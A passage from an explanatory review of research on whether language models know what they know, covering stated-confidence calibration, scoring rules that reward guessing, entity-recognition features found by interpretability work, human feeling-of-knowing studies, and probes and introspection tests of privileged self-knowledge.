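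Meyer and colleagues then kept each answer fixed and changed only the request for confidence. One version reworded the request for the probability of being right, and the other asked for the probability of being wrong. The stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A system that shows users only answers with confidence above 0.8 would therefore show or hide up to one answer in eleven depending on the wording.

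Grading errors can also make a model look overconfident, because a confident, correct answer that is marked wrong counts as a confident mistake. Automatic matching put DeepSeek's accuracy at 86%, because it marked answers such as "Hazell" wrong when the key said "James Hazell". After Meyer and colleagues checked the errors by hand, the figure was 90.9%.

#### When confidence ran the wrong way

By contrast, Mason and Anand tested four model families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) and found AUROCs of only 0.28 to 0.36 for stated confidence, well below the 0.5 of random guessing. They conclude that models report the highest confidence when they are making things up.

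Half of their questions had known answers, and the other half had none and asked about things like invented people, fictional diseases and future events. By their account, they scored each signal by how well it separated answerable from unanswerable questions, rather than right from wrong replies. A model that replies "there is no such disease" and adds that it is very confident has done well, but that reply would count against it if they scored stated confidence the same way.

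Such replies must have been common. The models handled 75.8% of all the questions correctly, counting a refusal to answer an unanswerable question as correct. Even if they answered every answerable question correctly, they must have handled at least half of the unanswerable ones correctly to reach that score. Some of the inversion could therefore come from confident and appropriate refusals. The models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

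Other studies don't find a general inversion. Meyer and colleagues found the opposite on ordinary trivia, with larger models. However, *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) partly supports the claim about invented facts. Kale sorted 200 wrong answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by type of error. Answers with fabricated facts had the highest average confidence, 76% after answering, and those with faulty reasoning had the lowest. So a low AUROC seems most likely on questions that lead models to fabricate facts, and Mason and Anand's result shouldn't be taken as a general description of how models report confidence.

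#### Other languages and local knowledge

Kale asked the two models for their confidence both before and after answering. Asking afterwards helped most in mathematics, where Claude's AUROC rose from 0.500, which is chance level, to 0.791. In logic puzzles, Claude's AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695, and its calibration also got worse. A 450-token output limit may have affected these results by cutting some solutions short.

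Kale also translated the questions into Marathi, an Indian language, and had native speakers write 201 new questions about local events from Marathi news. The table gives the calibration error for factual questions.

| Model and time of rating | English trivia | Translated trivia | Local questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 |
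| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 |

Translation affected GPT-5.4's calibration little and Claude's moderately, while both models were far worse calibrated on local questions. This suggests that missing knowledge hurts calibration more than an unfamiliar language does. The local questions also differed from the trivia in other ways, and Kale warns against attributing the whole gap to locality. How well confidence ranked the answers changed less than calibration did. GPT-5.4's confidence after answering had an AUROC of 0.606 on English trivia and 0.579 on local questions, a difference within the margin of error.

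These AUROCs are also far below those Meyer and colleagues found on TriviaQA. The models, prompts and questions differed. Kale also graded the trivia answers by automatic matching, so grading errors may account for some of the gap.

### Why tests can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, which is never less than the 0 points for abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong. Developers who train models to do well on such tests are therefore training them to guess.

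They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which means } p > t.$$

With a threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3. A model with 60% confidence would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain.

This argument explains why a model would answer when it is unsure, but it doesn't explain as well why the model would then state 95% confidence. A reward for right answers doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it gives the model no reason to state a high number or an honest one. Inflated numbers must have another cause, such as human raters who prefer answers that sound certain.

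Calibration alone doesn't prevent falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues proved that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because it has no pattern it can use to work out the rest. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that such errors aren't inevitable, since a model can abstain.

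Stating the threshold doesn't reliably make models abstain when they should. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four frontier models with such a rule. According to Moon, all four abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% each scored lower than it would have by never answering.

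In Moon's tests of small open models, the confidence threshold for answering hardly affected how often the models abstained. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line to the prompt that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less often at 90% than at 50%. Even when the prompt stated the probability that the answer was correct, their decisions to answer or abstain barely depended on whether that probability exceeded the threshold. A high abstention rate may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt more than the model's confidence.

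### Training for calibration

Training could also directly reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, for instance with the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24 and stating 100% gives 0.40, so exaggeration worsens the score. But the reward applies only to the questions used in training, just as a classifier's loss covers only its training distribution.

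Training P(IK) on more tasks improved its predictions on an unfamiliar one, GSM8K, but did not make its probabilities trustworthy there. After training on four tasks instead of one, P(IK) ranked the GSM8K problems better and had a lower calibration error on them, although its predictions went from mostly too low to too high.

Moon found that even a simple correction can fail to transfer from one dataset to another. A system recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and answered only when the result was above 75%. On questions from PopQA, which covers both popular and obscure subjects, it scored worse than if it had never answered. When the correction was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it made the system too cautious.

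Moon also trained OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters, to output better-calibrated confidence scores. In two of three training runs, it learned to output 29% for almost every answer. This reduced its average overconfidence but left the scores nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The same approach worked better on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to vary its scores.

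Training OLMo 3 to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold produced behavior that changed easily with the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, which was not used in training, the model answered only 1% of questions. When Moon added a request for a reply of a few words, the model answered more than 90%. These experiments used light fine-tuning on one set of trivia questions, so they don't rule out better results from larger models and more varied training.

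## Familiarity with a subject and knowledge of a fact

Suppose someone asks a language model where a famous footballer's mother was born. The footballer's name appeared thousands of times in the model's training data, but the mother's birthplace appeared rarely or never, so any answer the model gives will probably be wrong. Its confidence will still be high if it depends on how well the model recognises the name, but low, as it should be, if it depends on whether the model has learned this fact.

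Most questions can't show which explanation is right, because models usually know more about the subjects they recognise. There are four combinations:

| Subject | Fact | Example | Confidence if it follows the subject | Confidence if it follows the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Known | The footballer's nationality | High | High |
| Familiar | Unknown | The birthplace of the footballer's mother | High | Low |
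| Unfamiliar | Known | The title of an obscure poet's only book | Low | High |
| Unfamiliar | Unknown | The birthplace of the poet's mother | Low | Low |

The two explanations disagree only about unknown facts on familiar subjects and known facts on unfamiliar ones.

If a test has few questions about known facts on unfamiliar subjects or unknown facts on familiar ones, a measure of confidence can do well without any information about particular facts. Suppose a test has 5 questions of each of these two kinds, 45 about known facts on familiar subjects, and 45 about unknown facts on unfamiliar subjects. The model answers correctly when it knows the fact and incorrectly when it doesn't, and its confidence is equally high for every familiar subject and equally low for every unfamiliar one. A random right answer then has higher confidence than a random wrong one 81% of the time, and equal confidence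 18% of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.90. With 25 questions of each of the four kinds, it would be 0.50.

### The feeling of knowing in people

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in human memory. People who can't recall a name often feel sure they would recognise it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing, and they test it by asking people who have failed to recall an answer how likely they are to pick it out from a list, then showing them the list.

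In 1965, the psychologist Hart proposed that the feeling of knowing comes from an internal monitor that detects whether the answer is in memory. Koriat (1993), in *How do we know that we know?*, argued against such direct, privileged access. Koriat notes that feeling-of-knowing judgements predict recognition better than chance but far from perfectly, so they could come from indirect clues.

People may judge whether they know an answer partly by how familiar the question is. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) trained people on arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, varying how often they saw whole problems and how often they saw the parts. Before solving each problem, participants quickly judged whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or would have to compute it. Exposure to the parts was a better predictor of the feeling of knowing than knowledge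 of the answer was. For example, practice on 25 + 39 made people more likely to feel that they knew 25 × 39, which they had never seen.

An experiment with word pairs also supports this explanation, called the cue-familiarity account. In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992) used the first word of each pair as the cue for the second. Having people generate the second word instead of reading it improved recall but didn't change their feeling of knowing. Seeing the cue beforehand, in an unrelated task, strengthened that feeling without improving recall. With general-knowledge questions, however, earlier exposure to either the cue or the answer strengthened the feeling.

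Koriat's accessibility account is based on a different clue, the amount of information that comes to mind during the search for an answer, whether or not it is correct. In one experiment, people studied nonsense strings of letters and then tried to recall them. Their feeling of knowing rose with both the number of correct letters and the number of incorrect letters they recalled. The account also explains why the feeling is often accurate, since most of what comes to mind is correct. The number of letters recalled predicted later recognition about as well as the feeling did (correlations of 0.58 and 0.55).

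The feeling of knowing misleads people when a question brings the wrong things to mind. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) reports that when Israeli participants were asked which US state Yale University is in, none answered correctly and 42% gave a wrong state. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right one at 45% on average, but only 8% recognised it. No one answered a question about the less familiar College of William and Mary, and people rightly felt that they did not know. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995) found more generally that the more a question tended to bring answers to mind, the stronger the feeling was, regardless of whether people later recognised the right answer.

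Koriat and Levy-Sadot tested both clues together. They asked 40 students questions about familiar and unfamiliar subjects, such as who composed the music for the ballet *Swan Lake* or for the much less familiar *The Legend of Joseph*. In a preliminary study, the two kinds of question had been about equally hard, with 8.0% of answers correct for familiar subjects and 6.7% for unfamiliar ones. But the students put their chance of recognising the answer among four options at 49.2% for familiar subjects and 33.0% for unfamiliar ones. Guessing would give 25% in both cases.

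Other questions were about the choreographer instead of the composer. People can name more composers than choreographers, so a question about a composer should bring more candidates to mind. Asking about the composer strengthened the feeling of knowing mainly when the ballet was familiar. Koriat and Levy-Sadot conclude that a familiar name prompts a search of memory, and that whatever the search turns up then strengthens the feeling.

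### How language models recognise a name

Language models also have an internal signal for whether they recognise a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found it with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is a direction, $a_j(x)$ is its strength, and $b$ is a constant vector. For any given $x$, most of the strengths are zero. Ferrando and colleagues asked small open models, including Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a subject known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong.

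They then scored each direction by how much more often it was active on known subjects than on unknown ones. A direction active on 80% of known subjects and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. The best directions were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of subject. Other directions responded to unknown subjects, including misspelled or altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

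To test whether these directions affect the model's behaviour, they added a multiple of one to the activations while the model processed a question:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_j.$$

The experiments used the version of Gemma trained for conversation, which sometimes declines to answer questions about subjects it doesn't know. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made it decline almost all of 100 such questions, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced them slightly, and in one example made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The directions came from the model before its conversational training, which suggests that this training used an existing signal.

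The signal also affects how the model looks up facts. Attention heads move information between tokens in a transformer, and some of them normally copy a subject's attributes from its name to the place where the answer will appear. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made these heads attend less to the name, even when the subject was familiar.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an article for general readers, describes a related mechanism that the company's researchers found in an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They call such directions "features", although these differ from the last-layer features of an image classifier. Features that promote a "can't answer" reply are active by default whenever a user asks a question. If Haiku recognises the subject, "known entity" features suppress them and the model answers. For example, Haiku answers "basketball" when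 asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise.

Haiku named a seemingly random sport when the researchers strengthened the known-entity features for the Batkin question, and it sometimes expressed doubt when they weakened those features for the Jordan question. But activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and many of the effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The mechanism is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

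The known-entity features could explain errors about familiar subjects. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. The features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. Haiku seems to have recognised the name, which switched off its default refusal, and then made a plausible guess. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, describes a similar case in Arabic, in which Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The same kind of intervention still worked on this wrong answer.

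Ferrando and colleagues suggest that these directions might be a form of self-knowledge, perhaps limited to recalling facts. The directions contain information about what the model can answer, but only for a subject as a whole. The prompts used to find them gave the subject before the attribute, and a language model processes text from left to right. Its activations at the end of "Michael Jordan" are therefore the same whether the next words ask about his sport or his mother's birthplace. Ferrando and colleagues also left out subjects for which the model got exactly one attribute right, which would have shown how the directions respond when the model knows only some facts about a subject.

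They also looked for a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. In an earlier Gemma model, they found one with an AUROC of 0.732, measured after the model had processed the whole question. In ordinary text, the same direction is active on phrases about missing information, such as a statement that a cause is still under investigation. This direction is closer to a signal about the fact itself, but the questions covered both familiar and unfamiliar subjects, so familiarity could still account for some of the 0.732.

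### Errors about familiar subjects

If internal signals mainly reflect familiarity, they should detect errors about unfamiliar subjects but miss errors that draw on what the model has learned about a familiar one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12,293 factual questions with two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago would be an error of the second kind. The two names often appear together, so the model may produce "Chicago" by the same process that produces correct facts about him. (Cheang and colleagues give Obama having studied in Chicago as an example of a correct use of this association, but this is the same kind of mistake, since he taught there.) This resembles Koriat's accessibility account, in which wrong information that comes to mind strengthens the feeling of knowing as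 much as right information does.

Cheang and colleagues identified these errors by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and measuring how much its predictions changed. They classed an error as tied to the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 errors tied to the subject and 7,381 other errors.

They then tested five ways to separate correct answers from each kind of error. Three were probes, trained on the activations at the subject's name, on the attention paid to it, or on the activations at the last token before the answer. The other two were the probability of the answer and the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. These are the AUROCs:

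| Signal | LLaMA, errors tied to the subject | LLaMA, other errors | Mistral, errors tied to the subject | Mistral, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

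Every signal did well on the other errors but much worse on errors tied to the subject, where answer probability did no better than guessing. In both LLaMA tests, answer probability did about as well as page views, which contain no information from the model.

The definition of the two kinds of error exaggerates the contrast between them. An error counts as tied to the subject if it depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, and all other errors form the second group. Any signal related to this dependence would therefore appear to work well on one group and poorly on the other. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention. They also found that changing the activations at the name or at the last token affected correct answers and subject-tied errors in similar ways.

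The probes trained on subject-tied errors are more convincing evidence, because they could have used any difference in the activations. The best one reached only 0.69, even with 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 such errors to learn from. That is better than chance, so the activations may carry a weak signal about the fact itself, but the probe may also have learned which kinds of fact the model tends to get wrong.

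Errors tied to the subject matter most for popular subjects. They made up about 29% of all errors in the most popular third of categories Cheang and colleagues used, compared with about 1% in the least popular third. In the most popular third, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were errors tied to the subject and 34% were other errors. In the least popular third, the shares were 5%, 1% and 94%.

Training a model to decline questions has the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made errors not tied to the subject, and to keep answering 1,000 it had answered correctly. On new questions, it declined 82% of those where it had made the same kind of error, 28% of those where its error was tied to the subject, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It therefore treated subject-tied errors much like correct answers. Training it on subject-tied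 errors instead raised the 28% only to 33%.

The experiments show that several common signals miss these errors. But they used two small models and didn't test verbal confidence, so a larger model might still report low confidence in its wrong answers when asked.

### Recognition and accuracy in models of different sizes

If recognising a subject and knowing facts about it are different abilities, one might improve with model size while the other hardly changes. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, found this pattern in four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish language models.

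The main test used 42 famous athletes, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented names. The prompt asked who each person was and requested a one-sentence answer. Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity was within a layer just before the model answered. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, one measure is

$$\text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

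With four neurons, this inverse participation ratio (IPR) is 1 if only one neuron is active and 0.25 if all four are equally active. A second measure used the entropy of the same shares $p_i$. For each model, the table gives the better result from these two measures, the result of a trained probe, and the number of famous athletes for whom all five sampled answers were correct.

| Parameters | AUROC of concentration, famous or invented | AUROC of probe, famous or invented | All correct, strict grading | All correct, lenient grading |
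|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.984 | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.957 | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.972 | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Even the smallest model distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but it rarely described the famous athletes without error. Small models often identified the person correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world title that Lewandowski never won. Strict grading also penalised some answers that the length limit had cut off, so some of the errors weren't false claims.

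These AUROCs come from the best layer of each model, but choosing the best layer doesn't explain them. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and chose the best layer again, the AUROC rarely exceeded 0.74. The oddness of invented names doesn't explain them either, because the concentration measures separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00.

It was much harder to tell which famous athletes the models would describe correctly. For the largest model, a probe scored 0.929, but only 9 of the 42 athletes had descriptions that counted as incorrect. For the smallest model, a more lenient threshold split the athletes almost evenly between correct and incorrect, and the probe scored only 0.584. These results are too inconsistent, and come from too few athletes, to establish a reliable signal.

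Brzezinka concludes that semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning, detected wrong answers better than the concentration measures did, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 for the three larger models. But semantic entropy was tested on all 126 names, including invented ones that the models could hardly get right, so distinguishing familiar names from unfamiliar ones would by itself have raised its AUROC. The concentration measures were tested on the harder task of separating right answers from wrong ones among famous athletes only.

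The models hardly ever used their ability to recognise names when deciding whether to answer. Out of 2,520 sampled answers, two were refusals and one was hedged, although two thirds of the questions were about obscure or invented people. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, but it didn't prevent them. Given the same prompts, Gemma 4, a newer model with 12 billion parameters, declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure ones, but also for 7 of the famous ones. Whether a model acts on its recognition of a name therefore seems to depend on its training as well as its size.

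### Fame and knowledge in stated confidence

The evidence from larger models comes from their stated confidence. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared how well a model's stated confidence follows the fame of a subject with how well it follows whether the model knew the fact. It used 200 PopQA questions, half about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and half about those with the fewest.

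Each model was given a document containing a false answer, reasoned step by step, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and then gave its own answer. Most models had already been tested on each question without the document. The table shows how strongly confidence correlated with page views and with whether the model was correct in the earlier test. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

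| Model | Fame of the subject | Knowledge of the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.384 | 0.387 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended reasoning | 0.389 | 0.396 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.291 | 0.283 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.316 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.312 | 0.211 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.234 | 0.132 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning | 0.196 | 0.104 |

Claude's confidence followed the subject's fame and the model's knowledge about equally, while the confidence of GPT-4o, Llama and Gemini followed fame more closely than knowledge. Jeripity Venkata takes this to mean that the confidence these three models express partly reflects how famous the subject is.

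The gaps between the columns deserve some caution because the two aren't on quite the same scale. The fame column uses a rank correlation, while the knowledge column uses an ordinary correlation with a yes-or-no result. Models also know more about famous subjects, so each correlation partly reflects the other. Claude's equal figures could mean that its confidence follows knowledge, fame, or a mixture of the two.

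Looking only at obscure subjects removes most of this overlap. Within that group, page views had no relationship with confidence ($r = -0.005$), but models were still slightly more confident when they had earlier answered the question correctly ($r = 0.134$). This is evidence for some self-knowledge about individual facts, because the subject's fame can't explain it.

Knowledge of the fact accounts for only about 2% of the variation in confidence (0.134² ≈ 0.018). If the models had known half the facts and their ratings had followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.134 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.58. The coarse rating scale may hide some of the signal, since Gemini gave the highest rating in 91% of its responses.

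Within the obscure group, the models were also more likely to adopt the document's false answer when their confidence was low, while page views made no clear difference. But the models rated their confidence after reasoning about the document, so a low rating may partly reflect that they were already about to adopt its answer.

Page views are also an imperfect measure of how familiar a subject is to a model. Claude correctly described one of the obscure subjects, the Japanese amateur astronomer Tsutomu Seki, as a discoverer of comets and a guitar teacher, so it had some familiarity with the name. A model that knows one fact about an obscure person has probably seen the name more often than a model that knows none. The correlation of 0.134 could therefore still come partly from familiarity that page views don't capture.

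Asking many questions about the same subject would remove this ambiguity. If a model answers ten questions about one footballer, the name is equally familiar in all ten, so confidence that depends only on the name would have an AUROC of 0.5. A higher AUROC would show that the confidence also reflects something about the question. That could be knowledge of the answer, or only a sense that the birthplace of a player's mother is harder to know than the player's nationality.

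## Does a model know more about its own correctness than an outside observer?

An observer who knows nothing about a particular language model could still predict some of its errors, because some facts are harder to know than others. So when a model's confidence predicts its errors, that confidence may reflect only information the observer also has, such as how hard the question is.

### Four premises

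The argument from confidence to self-knowledge needs four premises:

1. The model's confidence predicts whether its answers are correct.
2. What anyone could see in the question and answer doesn't fully explain this.
3. The confidence depends on the model's own state, such as whether it has stored the fact.
4. The model uses this signal, for instance to decide whether to answer.

In a weak sense, a model has self-knowledge if it has reliable information about what it will get right, whatever the source of that information. A student who expects to fail a question because most of the class failed it has self-knowledge in this sense. Self-knowledge of this kind requires only the first premise, plus the fourth if the information must be available to the model itself and not just to researchers with a probe.

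The strong sense is privileged access, meaning the model has information about its own correctness that an observer of the same question and answer lacks. This sense needs all four premises. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares privileged access to hunger, which you can feel but other people have to infer from your behaviour. The paper also notes that a language model may not need privileged access to report, after writing a sentence, its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. When the prompt asks for a "factual" sentence, the model generally reports a low temperature, which anyone could guess from the request.

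Confidence predicts correctness for many models, but much better on some kinds of question than on others. The other three premises are harder to establish.

### Predicting another model's answers

If a model has privileged access to information about its own correctness, it should predict that correctness better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* by fine-tuning Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to each predict both its own results and the other's on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

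When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did. This is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because Qwen is more accurate on the subject matter (83.5% correct on MMLU, against 78.3% for Llama) and can grade Llama's answers. Xiao and colleagues therefore hid the answers, so that each model had to predict from the question alone. Llama then predicted its own results correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's results correctly 78.2% of the time.

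These two figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly and always predicting "right" would have done about as well as either model. Xiao and colleagues found similar patterns with other models and without training, but a ranking measure such as AUROC would be more informative.

In another comparison, they trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models. When it judged the answers of Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model, its AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.707 for Gemma's own P(True), the probability Gemma gives to its answer being true. The comparison favours Qwen, which learned from thousands of graded examples, while P(True) involved no training. A version of Qwen trained only on Gemma's answers reached 0.811. The other models' graded answers therefore helped predict whether Gemma was correct, although including them also meant more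 training data overall.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, found a similar pattern when they asked six models to name the word that fits a definition. Probes of a model's activations predicted better than chance which words it would fail to name, but the other five models' average failure rate on the same word was a better predictor than any of the probes. That average uses more information than the question alone, but none about the model being predicted.

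### Where models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like these can hide privileged access. They trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a target model would answer correctly. One probe used the target's own activations, and others used the activations of a different model processing the same question. The difference between them is the premium gap:

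$$\text{premium gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{best external}}.$$

The study used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Across all the questions, the gap mostly vanished. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Suppose an observer knows which of 100 factual questions model B gets right, and nothing about model A. If the observer predicts that A will do the same as B, the prediction is right for 80 questions, which looks like a good understanding of A, but wrong for the 20 on which the models differ.

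Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A gap now appeared in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but still not in mathematics, where the external probes did as well or better. This difference makes sense if a model's success with facts depends on what it happened to memorise, while a long calculation is hard for every model. The factual gap was also close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as expected if it comes from retrieving memorised facts.

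The gap is small, however. Ashuach and colleagues put it at about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. When the test also included a larger model as a possible observer, the three original models' advantage was between 0.015 and 0.034. The reported figures imply that the self-probes' AUROCs on these questions were only about 0.50 to 0.57.

The choice of questions also puts the external probe at a disadvantage. If model B's activations contain information about whether B will answer correctly, that information is misleading on every question where only one of the two models is right. The gap is therefore good evidence that activations contain something specific to each model, but some of the gap may come from misleading information about B instead of useful information about A.

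Much of what the probes detect also seems to be familiarity with the subject. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a sentence listing its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses ...". Probes on these sentences kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance on the factual datasets, but did no better than chance on GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems.

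Familiarity can be privileged information, because two models trained on different texts will recognise different names. The second premise could then be true of a model that has privileged information about which subjects appeared in its training texts, but none about which facts it knows. Ashuach and colleagues tested the lists on all the questions together, so their results don't show whether familiarity explains the gap where models disagree.

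### Tests that the input can solve

Some researchers have tested more directly whether models can report their internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) checked several of these results in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by measuring how well a simple classifier does with only the input.

In one of the original experiments, researchers trained a probe on a model's activations for short descriptions of wrong or innocent conduct. They labelled each description by the probe's score, showed the model some labelled examples, and had it label new ones. The model did well, but it may not have consulted its own activations, because the labels closely followed whether the conduct was wrong, which is clear from the text. Singh and colleagues shuffled the original right-and-wrong labels before training the probe. The new probe still measured a definite direction in the model's activations, but one unrelated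 to the meaning of the text. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

In another experiment, the prompt contradicted something the model had learned, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome rather than Paris. The model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its activations favoured each answer. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the input vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. The classifier matched or beat the models in all four tests. In the test with Gemma 3 27B, its accuracy was 57%, against 48% for the model. Singh and colleagues suspect a simple explanation, such as how often each name occurs in ordinary text.

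A classifier that sees only the input can't explain every result. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers add the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Claude models sometimes detected the injection, even though the concept appears nowhere in the text and an observer of the text could not know about it.

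Singh and colleagues repeated this test with open models and added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. Even when a manipulated prompt was one of the answer options, they couldn't reliably tell it from an injection. They seem to detect that something is unusual but not what it is. The Claude models may do better. In a separate test that required identifying an injected concept and repeating the sentence in the prompt, all of them got both right well above chance.

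The same controls apply to correctness, although these experiments don't test it. The experiments also show that the third premise is easy to satisfy. Everything a language model writes depends on its activations, including its judgement that a film review is positive, but that judgement wouldn't usually be called introspection. Singh and colleagues therefore want evidence that a model represents its own state as its own. They give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would detect many injections without understanding them.

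### Does confidence cause a model to abstain?

To test whether models use their confidence, researchers have to change it and see whether the models' behavior changes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* did this in the third of its four phases, all of which used difficult factual questions with four answer options.

In the first phase, the models had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. In the second, the models could abstain by choosing a fifth option, and GPT-4o did so on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase predicted these decisions, with an effect about ten times as large as that of any of the other factors, which were the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, and how easily relevant text could be retrieved. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer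 or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

The third phase used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations are openly accessible. The researchers took 25 questions with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, all answered correctly, and computed the difference, $v$, between the average activations for the two groups. They then added multiples of $v$ to the activations while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. With its activations unchanged, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions. The largest shift towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the largest shift towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

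In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was very cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma mostly ignored the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. This fits Moon's finding that a prompt's wording can matter more than its threshold.

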